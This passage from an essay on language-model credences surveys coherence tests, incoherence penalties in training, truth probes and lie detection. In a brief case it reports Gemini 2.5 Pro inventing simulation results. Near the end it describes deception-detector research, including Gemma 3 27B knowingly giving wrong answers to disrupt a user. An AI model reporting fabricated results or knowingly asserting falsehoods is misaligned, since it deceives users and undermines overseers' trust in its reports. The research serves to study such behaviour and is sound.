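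Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but have no persistent set of beliefs to draw on across chats. The first claim is well supported. But once a model has written 35 per cent for an event, it can get 65 per cent for the opposite event by subtraction, and it could do the same from any starting number. Coherence within a chat therefore satisfies something like Elga and Rayo's local coherence, but it does not show what credence the model would have given the opposite event if asked about it separately.

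The stock forecasts showed the same effect. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 events in one query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Putting an event and its opposite in one query reduced the profit less, and pairing events with little logical connection increased it. Jev did not benefit from grouped questions. When Li and colleagues sent it ten related questions in a single request, its answers changed no more than when they repeated a request. Receiving related questions together is evidently not enough if a system does not use one answer to work out the next.

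This should reassure ordinary users only slightly, because people ask most questions once, in a chat that contains no other version of the question for the model to be consistent with.

### Which kinds of equivalence these studies cover

Most of this evidence concerns rewordings and one-step logic. None of these studies compares credences in two sentences that only a long proof connects, like the two about the code of the safe. In the closest experiment, Filbry and colleagues invented some proteins and told the model how a measurement was distributed for each. They then gave the model one measurement and asked how likely each protein was. The answer follows from the prompt, but only through a page of arithmetic. Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 when it answered without reasoning first, and 0.967, the exact answer, when it reasoned.

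In a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed to run a simulation but had no means of doing so, and it reported invented results. It assigned 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. With access to a programming environment, it ran the simulation and assigned 0.266. This supports the view that limited computation excuses a wrong credence only until the model has the time and tools to calculate the right one. But the experiment compares credences with the right answer, and a model that gets the right answer from one description of a problem might still get it wrong from another.

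These studies also do not test pairs like "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair". Matta and colleagues come closest with two-part questions, such as "In what year was the director of *Fight Club* born?" (our example). They asked each whole question, then supplied the answer to the first part (here, the director's name) and asked only the second. In 31 per cent of cases the model was more confident about the whole question, which they count as a violation because the whole question is harder.

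Some of those cases may be coherent. A model that wrongly thinks Tarantino directed *Fight Club* might be very sure of Tarantino's year of birth, and so of its answer to the whole question. If it were then told that the director was Fincher, it could reasonably become less confident. A proper test would first establish that the model knows two names refer to the same person, then compare its credences in the same claim under each name.

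| Kind of equivalence | Evidence in these studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Paraphrased questions (Matta and colleagues; Filbry and colleagues) and two question formats (Dragonevskiy) | Mismatches are common, but noise and inexact paraphrases inflate some figures |
| One-step logical equivalence | "Not X" and "Y or Z" (Li and colleagues) | Average differences of 0.06 and 0.11 |
| Equivalence by long proof | No direct test; calculated probabilities (Filbry and colleagues) | Reasoning and tools largely corrected the answers |
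| Two names for one person | No direct test; two-part questions (Matta and colleagues) | Hard to interpret |

### Penalties for guaranteed profit

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes adding a bookmaker's largest guaranteed profit to the training loss. A computer would generate a set of events with known logical relations, and the model would state a probability for each. The linear program would then compute the penalty without needing to know which events happened.

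To cover rewording, the trainer would describe each event in several ways and count all the descriptions as one event. Any difference between them then allows a guaranteed profit, and the model pays for it. Andrews adds that each batch of questions should assign the model a single role, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. (Coherence can also guide the training of probes, or fine-tuning on labels that the model supplies itself.)

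Ordinary pretraining never compares a model's credence in one claim across two contexts, so a perfect predictor of Ada and Ben's writing can hold two credences in the same claim. Dragonevskiy has tried a simple penalty that makes this comparison. If p and q are the credences in a claim under two formats, the penalty is |p − q|/2. If they are the credences in a claim and its negation, it is |p + q − 1|/2.

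In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on true and false facts, with and without the penalty. The penalty nearly eliminated incoherence between claims and their negations, even for claims that were not in the training data. But in two of the four runs the model also stopped tracking the truth in its credences, and it did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that the model collapsed either by giving every claim a credence of 0.5 or by giving extreme credences that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

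A second experiment added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth the trainer knew. Averages over ten runs were as follows:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median guaranteed profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean guaranteed profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.914 |

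Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. In a further experiment with only the Brier penalty, the profit across formats stayed at 0.137, so the agreement between the two formats came from the no-arbitrage penalty. The Brier penalty alone did reduce the median on negations to 0.118, because training a claim towards 1 and its negation towards 0 already pushes their sum towards 1.

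The method also worked on a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model, from a second model family, but it was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs lost its accuracy. Four later runs with adjusted settings did not have this problem. The results show that the penalty can work, but all of these models are small by current standards and the claims came from templates, so it is unclear how well the penalty would work on a frontier model and free text.

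### Consistency without accuracy

The collapsed runs confirm the old worry that, as Andrews points out, a model can be perfectly coherent and have terrible beliefs. Logic constrains how credences fit together but does not determine which claims are true.

Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones always lowers the Brier penalty. This guarantee applies to someone who corrects the numbers after the model has produced them, but training may not move the model to the nearest coherent set. A training penalty on incoherence is zero for any coherent set of credences, including 0.5 for everything, and the model may find a more distant set easier to reach.

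Even then, a lower Brier penalty does not always mean more right answers. Suppose a model gives 0.6 and 0.2 to two wordings of a true claim. Averaging them to 0.4 lowers the total penalty from 0.80 to 0.72, but a user who treats anything above 0.5 as "true" goes from one right answer to none. When Dragonevskiy corrected an untrained model's credences in this way, reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent, but reconciling two wordings lowered it from 50 to 47.

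Defenders of coherence training can fairly say that nobody proposes to use the penalty alone. In the second experiment, the model trained with both the penalty and known facts became far more coherent with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its accuracy was 1.6 points higher than with training on facts alone, but that gain is within the variation between runs.

It might be better to train for accuracy and let coherence follow. According to Andrews, Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model for correct forecasts made it more coherent, although they had not targeted coherence. But Dragonevskiy found that training on facts alone made the model slightly less coherent. The tasks may explain the difference, because putting numbers on many uncertain events gives a model some practice in weighing them against each other, while learning to label isolated facts does not.

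### Training on the test

Coherence is attractive as a test because it can be checked without knowing the correct answers. Among the 15 models that forecast stock returns, low incoherence was a good sign of accuracy, but it may stop being one once developers train models with an incoherence penalty. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs, for example, would have scored very well on coherence, and only questions with known answers revealed the damage.

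Keeping some kinds of question out of training is one way to protect the test. Dragonevskiy trained on negations and changes of format but also tested transitivity, the rule that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The average guaranteed profit on transitivity fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, whereas training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. The benefit did not clearly extend to conjunctions in the first experiment.

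Testing the model on new wordings is a stricter check. The Phi model was trained with the penalty on sentences that begin with the Russian for "it is not the case that". On sentences with the unseen wording "it is false that", the median guaranteed profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. Most of the improvement therefore carried over, though the figure for the familiar wording was below 0.00001.

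The trainer can also make the test harder to memorize. Andrews suggests using a second model to search for new problems on which the first is incoherent. Dragonevskiy trained a small network to bet against the model without labeling the sound bets, and the network learned to put about three quarters of its stakes on them. A model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against the best possible bets.

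Someone who only wants consistent numbers may not mind that the test has lost its diagnostic value, as long as the model passes with the wordings users type. Anyone who wants to use coherence as evidence of knowledge needs to check accuracy separately, which again requires an answer key. It would also help to test kinds of equivalence that were not used in training. For a model trained on paraphrases and negations, two names for the same person, such as George Orwell and Eric Blair, would be a more informative test than more paraphrases.

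## Probes that read belief from a model's activations

Most of those measurements relied on what a model answered, or was about to answer. A probe reads the activations instead, so it might pick up a credence that the answers don't express. But it is hard to tell whether a probe has found belief or something that tends to accompany it. To address this, researchers have used coherence both as a training signal in place of labeled examples and as a test of finished probes.

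### Training with labels

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual method, which they took from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the rest false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran each statement through a model and kept the activations at a chosen layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation) for the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.

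In the simplest kind of probe, the activations are a list of numbers h, and the probe has a weight for each of them, w, and a constant b. Its output is

p = σ(w · h + b).

The term w · h is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Researchers call w a *truth direction* if it separates the two groups well. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small neural networks, which can separate the groups with more complicated boundaries. To check that a probe had not just learned something specific to one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

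Even a probe that passes this check may not measure the model's own credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does very well. The forecasts contain all of the uncle's information but are the opposite of what he believes. A probe is trained to match the labels, so it may similarly turn information in the activations into predictions that the model itself never makes.

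### Training with coherence

Labels also restrict a probe's training to claims whose truth people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They argued that truth obeys rules of consistency that few other features of a model are likely to obey, so one could find it by searching for a direction that obeys those rules. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, works as follows:

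1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write out each one with both answers, for example "Did Fincher direct Fight Club? Yes" and "Did Fincher direct Fight Club? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" version.
4. Train a probe on the results so that its two outputs for each question are consistent and confident.

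Step 3 removes the effect of the last word, which is the most obvious difference between the two versions. Suppose each activation were a single number. A question whose answer is yes gives 6 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and a question whose answer is no gives 4 and 2. The averages are 5 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". Subtracting these averages leaves +1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and +1 for the second, so the true version of each is now +1 and the false version is −1.

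Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. The loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the credences in a claim and its negation should. The second is small only when at least one output is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
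| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe could achieve a perfect score by giving 0.5 to everything if the loss had no confidence term, or by giving 0 to everything if it had no consistency term. But the confidence term also lets a probe that outputs 0.60 and 0.40 reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that at best such a probe shows which claims a model believes outright, and that its outputs are not credences.

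The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. The method therefore sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. In their main tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labeling was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50 per cent. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.70 for the first row.

With one model excluded because it had trained on most of the test datasets, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any general lean towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and their accuracy varied about twice as much from prompt to prompt. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent,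 but did not lower the accuracy of contrast-consistent search. At the time, these results looked like good evidence that a coherence condition could find what a model knew even when its answers were wrong.

### Negated sentences and the banana test

Probes did badly when researchers also used coherence as a test. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model from Meta, and added statements containing "not". Probes that were right about 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts were right about only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated versions, which is worse than chance. A second set of probes, whose training data included the original facts and 550 labeled negations about companies, was right about only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated versions.

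Contrast-consistent search did no better on plain statements paired with their negations, with an accuracy of 50 to 57 per cent, even though its loss was tiny. At two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann examined, the probes gave an average of 0.97 or more to sentences without "not" and 0.04 or less to sentences with it. Those outputs satisfy both terms of the loss because they add up to about 1 and are very confident. But the probes had learned to detect negation, which subtracting each group's average activation is meant to prevent.

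Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. For any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" if the question has the feature, and the reverse if it does not. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" has 25 letters, so this probe would output 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", even though Fincher did direct it.

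A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of dividing the questions in two, some other probe has the same loss and makes that division. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a simple linear probe could count letters. The feature a probe learns depends on what is easiest to read from the activations, which might be truth.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes find in practice. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the contrast-consistent probes instead perfectly separated the reviews by which word had been added. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on each review, the probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion. (Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes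 might only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt.) Another experiment changed the instructions instead of adding irrelevant text. For one model, an instruction to take each question literally made the probes more accurate on questions about common misconceptions, which should not happen if the probes were detecting knowledge already stored in the model.

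They also compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and has no coherence condition. The two methods made similar predictions, so the early success of contrast-consistent search probably owed more to the use of paired answers than to the consistency term. Later work such as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by removing prominent features other than knowledge before the search.

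### The layer matters

Those results concern models that are now several years old, and newer results on negation are better. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), traced the failure on negated statements to two directions in the activations. True statements lie on the same side along one direction whether or not they contain "not", while along the other the sides swap when a statement is negated. A classifier that used both directions separated simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

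In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) then repeated the analysis at every layer. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes that were almost perfect on the affirmative statements scored close to 0 on the negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

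A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce the reversal. It would give "Paris is not in Australia" a low value, although the statement is true, because Paris and Australia do not belong together. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the direction that tracks truth with or without negation explained about 10 per cent. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the direction that tracks truth with or without negation explained more. The model seems to compute the effect of "not" after it has matched the city to the country.

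This does not fully explain the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on activations from the last nine of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, well past the middle. Their model was older, their probe was more flexible, and their facts were more varied than the template sentences about cities, which are an easy case. Any of these differences could be responsible.

The newer probes still failed under other changes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Probes also did poorly when the model had to keep count. A probe trained on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. All four models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Harder sentences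 also tended to be longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

The evidence is mixed on whether probes still work when statements are reworded without changing their truth value. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on a model's answers in their original form scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only put a phrase such as "Simply put" in front of the answer. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed statements more drastically by adding typing errors, rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered set, so a poor score could not come from using an old probe on unfamiliar input. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like the model's training data. Negation caused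 no such loss for their nonlinear probe, which suggests that the earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not the models.

Haller and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the models' knowledge. The same decline in a version of the yes/no ratio, which uses no probe, supports this explanation. They also found that probes declined just as fast on questions the model could answer correctly. However, the model answered those questions in their original wording, so this comparison does not show how it would have answered the altered versions.

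None of these scores measures formulation invariance directly. They depend only on how a probe ranks statements, so a probe that ranks them the same way in two wordings would score equally well on both, even if its values were near 0.9 in one and near 0.6 in the other. A study of formulation invariance needs to compare the probe's readings on the two wordings of each statement.

### What the belief stability studies changed

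Two related studies measured how far judgments moved, but they varied the assumptions or the conversation around a claim and left its wording alone.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and the meanings of words. The researchers placed 100 other statements before each question. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers then measured the share of true statements that a model stopped judging true. For city locations, the typical model's share was 51 or 53 per cent after the invented statements, depending on how the researchers made up the names, and 27 per cent after the fictional ones.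 For the meanings of words, it rose to 67 per cent after one set of invented statements.

They also retrained the probes with the fictional or invented statements labeled as true. In every domain, the retrained probes dropped fewer than 8 per cent of their earlier judgments. The prompting and probing experiments changed different things, so together they don't show that a model's inner beliefs are more stable than its answers. The prompting experiment placed 100 strange statements before the question, while the probing experiment changed only the probe's training labels and left the activations for the test statements the same. Comparing the two would require putting the strange statements in the prompt and reading the activations there.

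*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measures how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. A probe assigns each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. For each statement P that the probe classes as believed, the researchers apply the probe to the sentence "Given x, P" for every other statement x that it does not class as disbelieved. The stability of P is the share of these sentences for which the probability of truth stays above a threshold. A model's average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about city locations, 0.71 for medical treatments and 0.74 for word meanings. At most 0.21 per cent of the sets of readings satisfied the study's coherence conditions exactly, but an adjustment of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject, was typically enough to make them coherent.

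The researchers then found that this measure predicted models' behavior on average, but only weakly in any one model. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model's answer three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its answer moved more for the less stable belief. The difference was typically only 0.01 to 0.03 per challenge, and its confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

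### Three explanations for a disagreeing probe

Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and 0.4 to "The dog is to the left of the cup". The probe may be faulty. It might respond to the word "left", or to which object comes first, while the model has the same credence in both sentences.

Another possibility, the hyperintensional reading, is that the probe is right and the model has different attitudes to the two sentences. That would be odd for a competent speaker in the case of the cup and the dog, but it could be reasonable for someone like Tom in the case of "George Orwell is a writer" and "Eric Blair is a writer". On Elga and Rayo's picture, the model might use a different row of its access table for each sentence.

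Alternatively, the model may have no belief about the matter. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, suggest that a language model's beliefs, where it has any, arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that can conflict. They say that if several probes give very incoherent readings, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics. Having no belief differs from having a credence of 0.5. A model that has good reason to think a coin is fair should give 0.5 to heads however the claim is worded, whereas readings for "Norminsk is in Jamoates" might take any value.

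The readings alone cannot show which explanation is right, but the three tests below could help. Each prediction is an inference from one of the explanations, and all of them assume that the two sentences are equivalent.

| Test | If the probe is faulty | If the model has two attitudes | If the model has no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the difficulty of the equivalence and the amount of rewording separately | The gap follows the wording | The gap follows the difficulty, or how obscure the connecting fact is | The gap changes unpredictably, even with irrelevant details |
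| Have the model act on each sentence | It acts the same way on both | It acts differently, as the readings predict | It makes no stable choice on either |
| Show it why the sentences are equivalent | The gap stays | The gap closes | The readings may converge, but on a value that depends on the prompt |

### Difficulty or surface features

The more two equivalent sentences differ in wording, the harder it usually is to recognize that they are equivalent, so a tester has to choose sentences that separate the two effects. A French translation of "The code of the safe is 7,919" changes almost every word, but the equivalence is obvious to a bilingual reader. "The code of the safe is the thousandth prime number" and "The code of the safe is the next prime number after 7,907" share most of their words, but showing that they are equivalent takes a long calculation. If a probe's outputs differ more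 between the original and its translation than between the two sentences about primes, the cause is more likely to be a surface feature than the difficulty of recognizing the equivalence.

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) made a similar comparison using models' answers to word problems. Answers split across three versions of a problem 122 times when the quantities were rewritten as fractions or in other units, and 15 times when the words changed but the numbers didn't. This fits the idea that calculation matters, since converting units takes a little arithmetic, but the rewriting also changed the digits, which are a surface feature. All but one of the 122 splits were false alarms, so disagreement was a poor sign that a model had the problem wrong.

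Sometimes the sentences are not equivalent. *FormInv* (2026), a test of whether models handle reworded mathematics consistently, includes an audit of its own paraphrases. In one theorem, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. In the paraphrase, a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part, which is false because 3 divides 4 + 5 but neither 4 nor 5. Several models correctly rejected the paraphrase. A tester who had not checked it would have counted their correct answers as inconsistency.

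Even with good pairs, a gap that grows with difficulty might have nothing to do with belief. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes harder to read off the activations as the model has to perform more steps. A probe may therefore be unreliable on hard sentences, whatever the model believes about them. One can control for this by testing the probe on other equally hard sentences whose truth the model demonstrably knows. If the probe does badly there, its disagreement about the thousandth prime is not evidence of two attitudes.

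### Whether behaviour follows the probe

If the gap between the readings is real, it should affect the model's behaviour, such as the directions it gives for finding the cup. A bet allows a more exact prediction. Offered a bet that costs 60 pence and pays a pound, a model with the readings above should accept when it uses the "right" sentence and decline when it uses the "left" one.

A match between readings and choices is only a correlation. The word "left" might lower the reading and independently make the model more cautious. To rule this out, the tester can shift the activations along the probe's truth direction. If the model uses what the probe reads, its choice should change, but an equally large shift in a random direction should not change it. This tests for use, one of four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for belief-like representations. The forecasts in the story of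 the uncle fail this test because changing them would not change which stocks he buys.

Stable choices are the best evidence against the third explanation. A tester could repeat each bet with different irrelevant remarks in the prompt. If the model always accepts the bet on the first sentence and declines the bet on the second, it has some attitude to each. If its choices on a single sentence vary, there may be nothing stable for the probe to measure.

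### Whether the proof closes the gap

If a gap comes from ignorance of the equivalence, like Tom's, adding the missing fact or a proof to the prompt should close it.

This test is harder to run with probes than with answers because the added text changes the activations. Poulis and colleagues found that even a short question before a statement can turn the truth direction nearly perpendicular to its original orientation. A probe trained on bare sentences might then return similar values for both sentences only because it can no longer tell true sentences from false ones. Before interpreting a closing gap, the researcher therefore has to train the probe on sentences that follow a proof and check that it still separates true sentences from false ones after both the relevant proof and the unrelated control proof.

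No proof should be needed to show that the two sentences about the cup and the dog mean the same. If the probe's gap persists after the prompt explains this and the model agrees, the most natural explanation is a faulty probe. But if the model also keeps making different bets on the two sentences, the gap is a fact about the model, however irrational.

### What an invariant probe can hide

One could try to avoid these problems by training the probe to give equivalent sentences the same value, and Hess and Levine show how. Like De Bona and Staffel, they measure incoherence by distance from coherence, which lets them extend the consistency term of contrast-consistent search to many rephrasings and many related events. If we use the distance that reproduces the original term for a claim and its negation, the penalty for two wordings of one claim is the squared difference between their readings,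 so readings of 0.8 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.16.

A linear probe can satisfy this requirement only by ignoring part of the activations. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations for two equivalent sentences. The probe gives them the same value exactly when

w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0,

that is, when its weights cancel out everything that differs between the two. If the model represents Orwell as a writer and Blair as someone who drinks coffee, that information lies in the difference between the activations for the two sentences. The requirement makes the probe blind to it. Someone who wanted to know whether the model was in Tom's position would read the same number twice and conclude that it was not.

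Requiring a linear probe to give the same value to obvious rewordings can also constrain it on harder pairs, by a version of the chain argument. The difference between the first and last activations in a chain of sentences is the sum of the differences at each step. If the probe's weights map each of those differences to zero, they also map the sum to zero, so exact invariance across the obvious steps of a long proof forces invariance between its first and last sentences. Each independent difference also removes one degree of freedom from the probe. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, so exact invariance across 4,096 independent differences would force a linear probe to give every sentence the same value. Using a penalty instead of an exact requirement weakens these effects but doesn't remove them.

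Even the original contrast-consistent search discards information when it averages. Outputs of 0.80 and 0.40 for "Yes" and "No" are incoherent, but they yield the same final answer, 0.70, as the coherent outputs 0.70 and 0.30. The lost information may be substantial. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* compared models' reports about a claim and its opposite, and found that for every model, with or without evidence, the sum differed from 1 by more than the reports varied under paraphrase. A probe that forced the sum to 1 would have concealed this mismatch. Phrasing the opposite with an explicit negation made the mismatch larger for two models and smaller for a third, so trouble with "not" cannot be the whole explanation.

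Treating the probing of belief as a measurement problem gives a good reason to require the same reading for some pairs of sentences. Without such a requirement, nobody can distinguish a faulty probe from an inconsistent model, and any error in the probe could be mistaken for a fact about the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what one should make of very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". If the aim is to measure belief about the state of the world that a sentence describes, a reading that varies with the wording contains an error by definition.

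*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns written descriptions of a model's activations and not truth probes, offers a way to make the reply exact. It splits a score into two parts, one that depends on the meaning of a text and one that depends on its form:

reading = g(meaning) + e, where e is never larger than ε in either direction.

The readings for two sentences with the same meaning can then differ by at most 2ε, so paraphrases give an estimate of how much of a reading comes from form. But the split defines a text's meaning as the class of its paraphrases, so anything that varies within the class counts as form. With sentences about Orwell and Blair, the dispute is over whether the change of name is only a change of form.

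Both sides can accept the calculation if it uses only paraphrase pairs that both regard as having the same content, such as the cup and the dog. Suppose a probe trained without an invariance penalty gives readings that differ by at most 0.06 within each of hundreds of such pairs, but by 0.50 between the Orwell and Blair sentences. If changing a name affects a sentence's form no more than the other rewordings do, form can account for about 0.06 of that gap. The remaining 0.44 needs another explanation, and the tests of behaviour and of added facts can be used to look for one. With the penalty, the two readings would have been nearly equal, which would have hidden the gap.

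## Lie detection when belief depends on wording

Suppose a model tells a user that the cup is to the right of the dog, and a probe gives a reading of 0.05 for "The dog is to the left of the cup". Even if the probe works well, its reading is for a sentence the model did not say. Whether the model lied depends on what counts as a lie, and on whether rejecting one of these sentences amounts to rejecting the other.

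### What counts as a lie

To *lie* is to assert something one believes to be false. Someone who says something false but believes it is mistaken, not lying. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" isn't lying either, because he isn't asserting it. A speaker can also mislead without lying. Suppose Tom doesn't know that Eric Blair is George Orwell, and he asks a café owner whether any writers come in. The owner, who knows that Blair is Orwell, answers, "Well, Eric Blair comes in for coffee." The answer is true, but Tom will conclude that no writers come in.

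Believing a claim is false means having a credence in it close to 0. Someone who asserts a claim while their credence in it is 0.5 is bluffing.

The definition of lying in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement, but the one in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) does not. The difference matters for a case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, received a prompt with a multiple-choice question about viruses, a claim that the right answer would help make a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have knowingly given a false answer, but a speaker who admits this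 can hardly expect anyone to believe the answer.

Under any of these definitions, only something with beliefs can lie, so if Hofweber and colleagues are right that purely pretrained models have no beliefs, those models cannot lie. Hofweber and colleagues' notion of revealed belief does not apply to liars.

### Which sentence the speaker rejects

If the objects of belief are sets of possible situations, a tester can use any equivalent wording to find out what a model believes. If belief also depends on wording, a speaker can sincerely assert one sentence while rejecting an equivalent one, so the claim that "the model believes otherwise" is incomplete until someone specifies the wording. A natural rule is that speakers lie if they reject the sentence, as worded, when they assert it. This rule gives different results for the four kinds of equivalence.

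Suppose someone tells you that the cup is to the right of the dog but privately denies that the dog is to the left of the cup. You would conclude that they had lied to you, because a person who understands both sentences can't accept one and reject the other. You would conclude the same about a model that treats the sentences as equivalent when it sees them together. The model might not have lied if it had mixed up "left" and "right" in one conversation. But it should then make the same mistake in other tasks, such as giving directions to the cup, and anyone who offers this explanation should check that it does.

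Suppose a model asserts "Paris is in France and Proust was French" but rejects "Proust was French and Paris is in France." Both sentences use the same words, so confusion over what a word means can't explain the difference. Either the measurement method is faulty or the model rejects one of the halves. If repeated measurements rule out a fault, the assertion was a lie.

Suppose a clerk says that a safe's code is 7,919 but denies that it is the thousandth prime. If the clerk has never counted the primes, both answers are sincere and the denial is a mistake. The denial would be a lie if the clerk had counted them and remembered the result. A model that could have done the calculation but didn't was careless rather than dishonest. Its written reasoning may show whether it did the calculation.

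Tom, finally, is sincere when he says that Eric Blair is not a writer. A large model that says the same may have failed to use the fact that "Orwell" is Blair's pen name. Error is the better explanation if the model withdraws the statement as soon as the prompt mentions the pen name. But if it has just looked up Blair's novels under "Orwell" in the same conversation, the statement was a lie.

These verdicts depend on what was available to the speaker at the time. Cooney and colleagues account for this in their definition, which requires the model to know it is lying in the context where it lies. They report that some earlier work counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. In Elga and Rayo's terms, a belief from any row of the model's access table could count under the earlier rule, while only the row that applied when the model spoke counts under the stricter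 one.

### Whether models connect assertion with belief

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. This is *Moore's paradox*, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing that it is raining when they assert it, and then deny that they believe it. Liars exploit the same connection between assertion and belief.

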